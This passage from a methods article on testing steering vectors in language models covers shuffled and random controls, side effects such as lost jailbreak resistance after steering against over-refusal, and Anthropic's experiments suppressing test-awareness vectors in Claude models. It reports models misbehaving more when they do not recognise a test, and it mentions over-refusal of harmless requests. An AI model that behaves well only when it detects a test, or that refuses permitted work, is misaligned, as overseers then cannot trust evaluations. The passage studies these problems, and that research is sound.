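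In Luo and colleagues' main experiment, *A* was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58, compared with 0.01 for random vectors. A quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original. Four of the 320 had a larger effect than the original, and their similarities ranged from 0.80 to 0.93. Because of those four, the learned vector failed the preregistered comparison with shuffled vectors (adjusted *p* = 0.016, threshold 0.01). Luo and colleagues let that result stand. They point out that the statistical test can still be valid, but it doesn't compare the vector with alternatives free of its content.

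The same flaw probably explains why shuffled vectors were the comparison that Raj's learned vectors clearly beat least often, since Raj rescaled the shuffled vectors too. It also explains how shuffled vectors can have almost no effect on average even though many have large effects individually, because about as many resemble the flipped vector as the original. Reporting how similar the shuffled vectors are to the original is a simple precaution that takes no further runs of the model. Swapping exactly half of the pairs should also help, because it cancels whatever all the pairs share. Luo and colleagues used a design like this in a later experiment, swapping eight of every 16 pairs.

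A vector can work without being very close to the original. Among the study's 960 control vectors, those with a similarity to the original of about 0.3 had 73% of its effect, and those with about 0.5 had 85%. Beating random vectors is therefore good evidence that the general direction matters, but poor evidence that the researcher has found the model's own representation of the concept. These figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model, and Luo and colleagues did the analysis after seeing the results.

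### Side effects outside the test

A vector can pass all these controls and still have effects that its label doesn't describe. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, studied steering against over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They checked whether the steered model kept its general abilities, whether it still refused harmful requests, and whether it still refused them when a jailbreak preceded the request.

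These results are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model steered with an averaged difference vector. The examples used to compute the vector included refusals of harmful requests, to help the model keep refusing them.

| Measure | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Answers harmless requests that sound dangerous | 84% | 92% |
| Responds safely to harmful requests | 97% | 93% |
| Responds safely to harmful requests with a jailbreak | 55% | 27% |

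Goyal and Daumé tested five steering methods in four models. Safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations, by 5 to 30 points, while the change on ordinary harmful requests ranged from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 5. A sign-flip test scored only on over-refusal would not have detected the loss under jailbreaks. Testing random vectors under the same jailbreaks would help show whether that loss comes from what the steering vectors represent or from the kind of disturbance described in *The Rogue Scalpel*.

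Limiting general disruption doesn't guarantee that a vector is specific either. In *SteeringControl*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) normally discarded any vector that changed the model's output on ordinary instructions by more than a set KL divergence. Steering to reduce bias or hallucination, or to make the model answer harmful requests, could still change other behaviours considerably, depending on the model and the method.

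Luo and colleagues used mirrored questions to check whether a steering vector's label was accurate. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one prompt in which the user has the fact wrong and one in which the user has it right. A vector that makes a model more truthful should help with the mistaken users without hurting the others. They tested two models with two automatic scores each. Steering improved the score with mistaken users in all four cases, but worsened it with correct users in three. The vector seems to have made the models more likely to contradict users rather than more accurate.

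The results differed when people rated free text. DeepSeek-V2-Lite stated the correct fact to mistaken users 17 percentage points more often and did no worse with other users, while Qwen3-14B hardly changed. So even with good controls, the conclusion about what a vector does can depend on how researchers measure its effect.

### Suppressing test awareness in Claude

A model might behave well in safety tests only because it recognises them. Anthropic has looked into this by subtracting vectors associated with being tested and checking whether Claude then behaves worse. If it does, Claude may have behaved well before because it recognised the test, or the steering may just have disturbed Claude.

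Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes 100 staged scenarios that tempt the model to act unethically. Without steering, the model said it might be in a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Subtracting test-awareness vectors made these remarks less common and, for some vectors, raised the rate of misbehaviour to as much as 8% or 9%. As a control, Anthropic steered with ten random *features*, which are directions learned by a separate network that breaks activations into simpler components. Random features of the same length as the test-related ones reduced the remarks by less and produced no misbehaviour.

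So steering with an arbitrary vector of that size wasn't enough to make the model misbehave. But the test-awareness vectors might also represent good behaviour, in which case subtracting them would remove both. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility but considers it less likely, because the prompts used to build the vectors don't mention good or bad conduct.

In simulated conversations that probe Claude Opus 4.5 for bad behaviour, suppressing test awareness modestly increased misbehaviour, but suppressing random features had a similar, weaker effect. Anthropic concluded that some of the increase, though probably not all, came from the steering itself. In tests of sycophancy and willingness to deceive users, random features sometimes changed the scores about as much as the test-awareness vectors did. If Anthropic had used only an unsteered baseline, it could have mistaken all of these changes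 for evidence that the model behaves well because it knows it is being tested.

In February 2026, Anthropic used a closer control for Claude Opus 4.6, building the control vectors from pairs of sentences with similar structure but no connection to testing or ethics, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". These vectors serve the same purpose as a neutral text, such as the handbook on careful work that Lowet and Kurzeja compared with a constitution. They control for the method of building the vector as well as the size of the disturbance.

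One of the four test-awareness vectors moderately increased misbehaviour in the simulated conversations, mostly by making the model more willing to help with misuse. The other three and the controls had much smaller effects. Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests, or that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, including in real use. The controls can't distinguish these explanations because both attribute the effect to the vector's content.

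It is also hard to know whether the steering removed the model's awareness of being tested or only its talk of it. Commenting on the Opus 4.5 tests, *Tim Hua's Shortform* suggested steering until the model never mentions being tested. A reply warned that the vector may shift several traits at once, including the model's readiness to mention it. In a blackmail scenario with Opus 4.6, steering nearly eliminated remarks about being tested, but a tool that translates activations into text still found signs of awareness fairly often.

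These experiments only subtract the test-awareness vectors, so they aren't full sign-flip tests. Adding the vectors would reveal little in scenarios where the model never misbehaves anyway. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steers open models in both directions and reports that the effect on safety differs between models.

Another approach uses a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. Hua and colleagues, in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to write code differently when it recognised a test, then used steering to make it behave as it did outside tests. Anthropic reused their contrasting prompts for both Opus models.

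### A five-arm test

To separate content from disturbance, a sign-flip test needs five arms: baseline, original, flipped version, matched control and removal. The steps below are for a steering vector, with notes where training differs.

1. **State the mechanism and the predicted sign.** For example, "adding this vector moves activations towards those of honest answers, so honesty will rise". If the intervention acts at more than one stage, predict the sign at each.
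2. **Set the strengths without looking at the behaviour.** Luo and colleagues do this with unrelated prompts only, so that nobody can tune the strength to get the desired result. Use several strengths, with the same magnitudes under both signs.
3. **Run all five arms on the same questions.** Give the control vectors both signs too. For removal, delete the component of the activations along the vector. Since zero may not be neutral, one option that Siu and colleagues include is to replace the component with its average value on the negative examples. In training, the control could be neutral documents or random rewards, and removal means taking the content out of data that already contains it.
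4. **Repeat with enough controls and seeds.** If *k* of *B* control vectors do at least as well as the original, the *p*-value is (1 + *k*)/(*B* + 1). With 20 controls it can't fall below 0.048, and reaching 0.01 takes 99. Training needs several runs per arm, because two runs on the same data can end up with different behaviour.
5. **Test the label and the side effects.** Use a second measure of the behaviour, mirrored questions where possible, and conditions such as jailbreaks that might expose damage. Count broken answers separately.
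6. **Score the result.** Calculate the sign-dependent and sign-independent parts for the original and for every control, then compare them.
7. **Check that the test can detect an effect before reporting that there is none.** Luo and colleagues did this with vectors whose similarity to the original they knew. They also confirmed that a vector for switching from English to French could pass their full set of tests.

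Suppose a researcher builds an honesty vector and predicts that adding it will make a model more honest. These are invented results at full strength, with 99 random control vectors matched on disruption:

| Arm | Honest answers | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60% | |
| Original (vector added) | 78% | +18 |
| Flipped (vector subtracted) | 50% | −10 |
| Matched control (average over both signs) | 65% | +5 |
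| Removal | 52% | −8 |

The original intervention has a sign-dependent part of 14 points and a sign-independent part of 4 points. None of the 99 controls has a sign-dependent part above 6 points. The controls produce a sign-independent part of 5 points, close to the original's 4, which suggests that disturbance explains this part of the original's effect. At half strength, the original gives 68% and the flipped version 54%, so the sign-dependent part is 7 points and the sign-independent part is 1 point. Doubling the strength therefore doubled the sign-dependent part and quadrupled the sign-independent part, as expected from the slope and curvature terms.

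Removing this direction from the unsteered model lowers honesty by 8 points, while removing the control vectors changes nothing. The unsteered model's honesty therefore seems to depend partly on this direction. The researcher can conclude that the vector's content accounts for about 14 of the 18 points gained. Whether "honesty" is the right name depends on the tests in step 5. If the steered model also contradicts users who are right, "contrariness" might be a better label.

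Other results would support different conclusions. The changes below are in percentage points from the baseline, and the prediction is still that the original raises honesty.

| Original | Flipped | Control | Removal | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +14 | −14 | 0 | 0 | The content can control honesty, but the unsteered model doesn't rely on this direction, or other parts of the model make up for its loss. |
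| +9 | +8 | +8 | 0 | Disturbance, format or extra training explains nearly all of the gain. |
| +9 | +8 | 0 | 0 | The cause is something that both versions share and the control lacks, such as the topic. |
| 0 | −12 | 0 | −10 | The model already uses this content, and adding more doesn't help. |
| −14 | +14 | 0 | +8 | The content matters, but the predicted sign was wrong. The new prediction needs new data. |
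| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No conclusion, unless the test can detect a known effect. |

Without the control arm, a gain caused by the topic looks the same as one caused by extra training. OpenAI's chat results have this problem.
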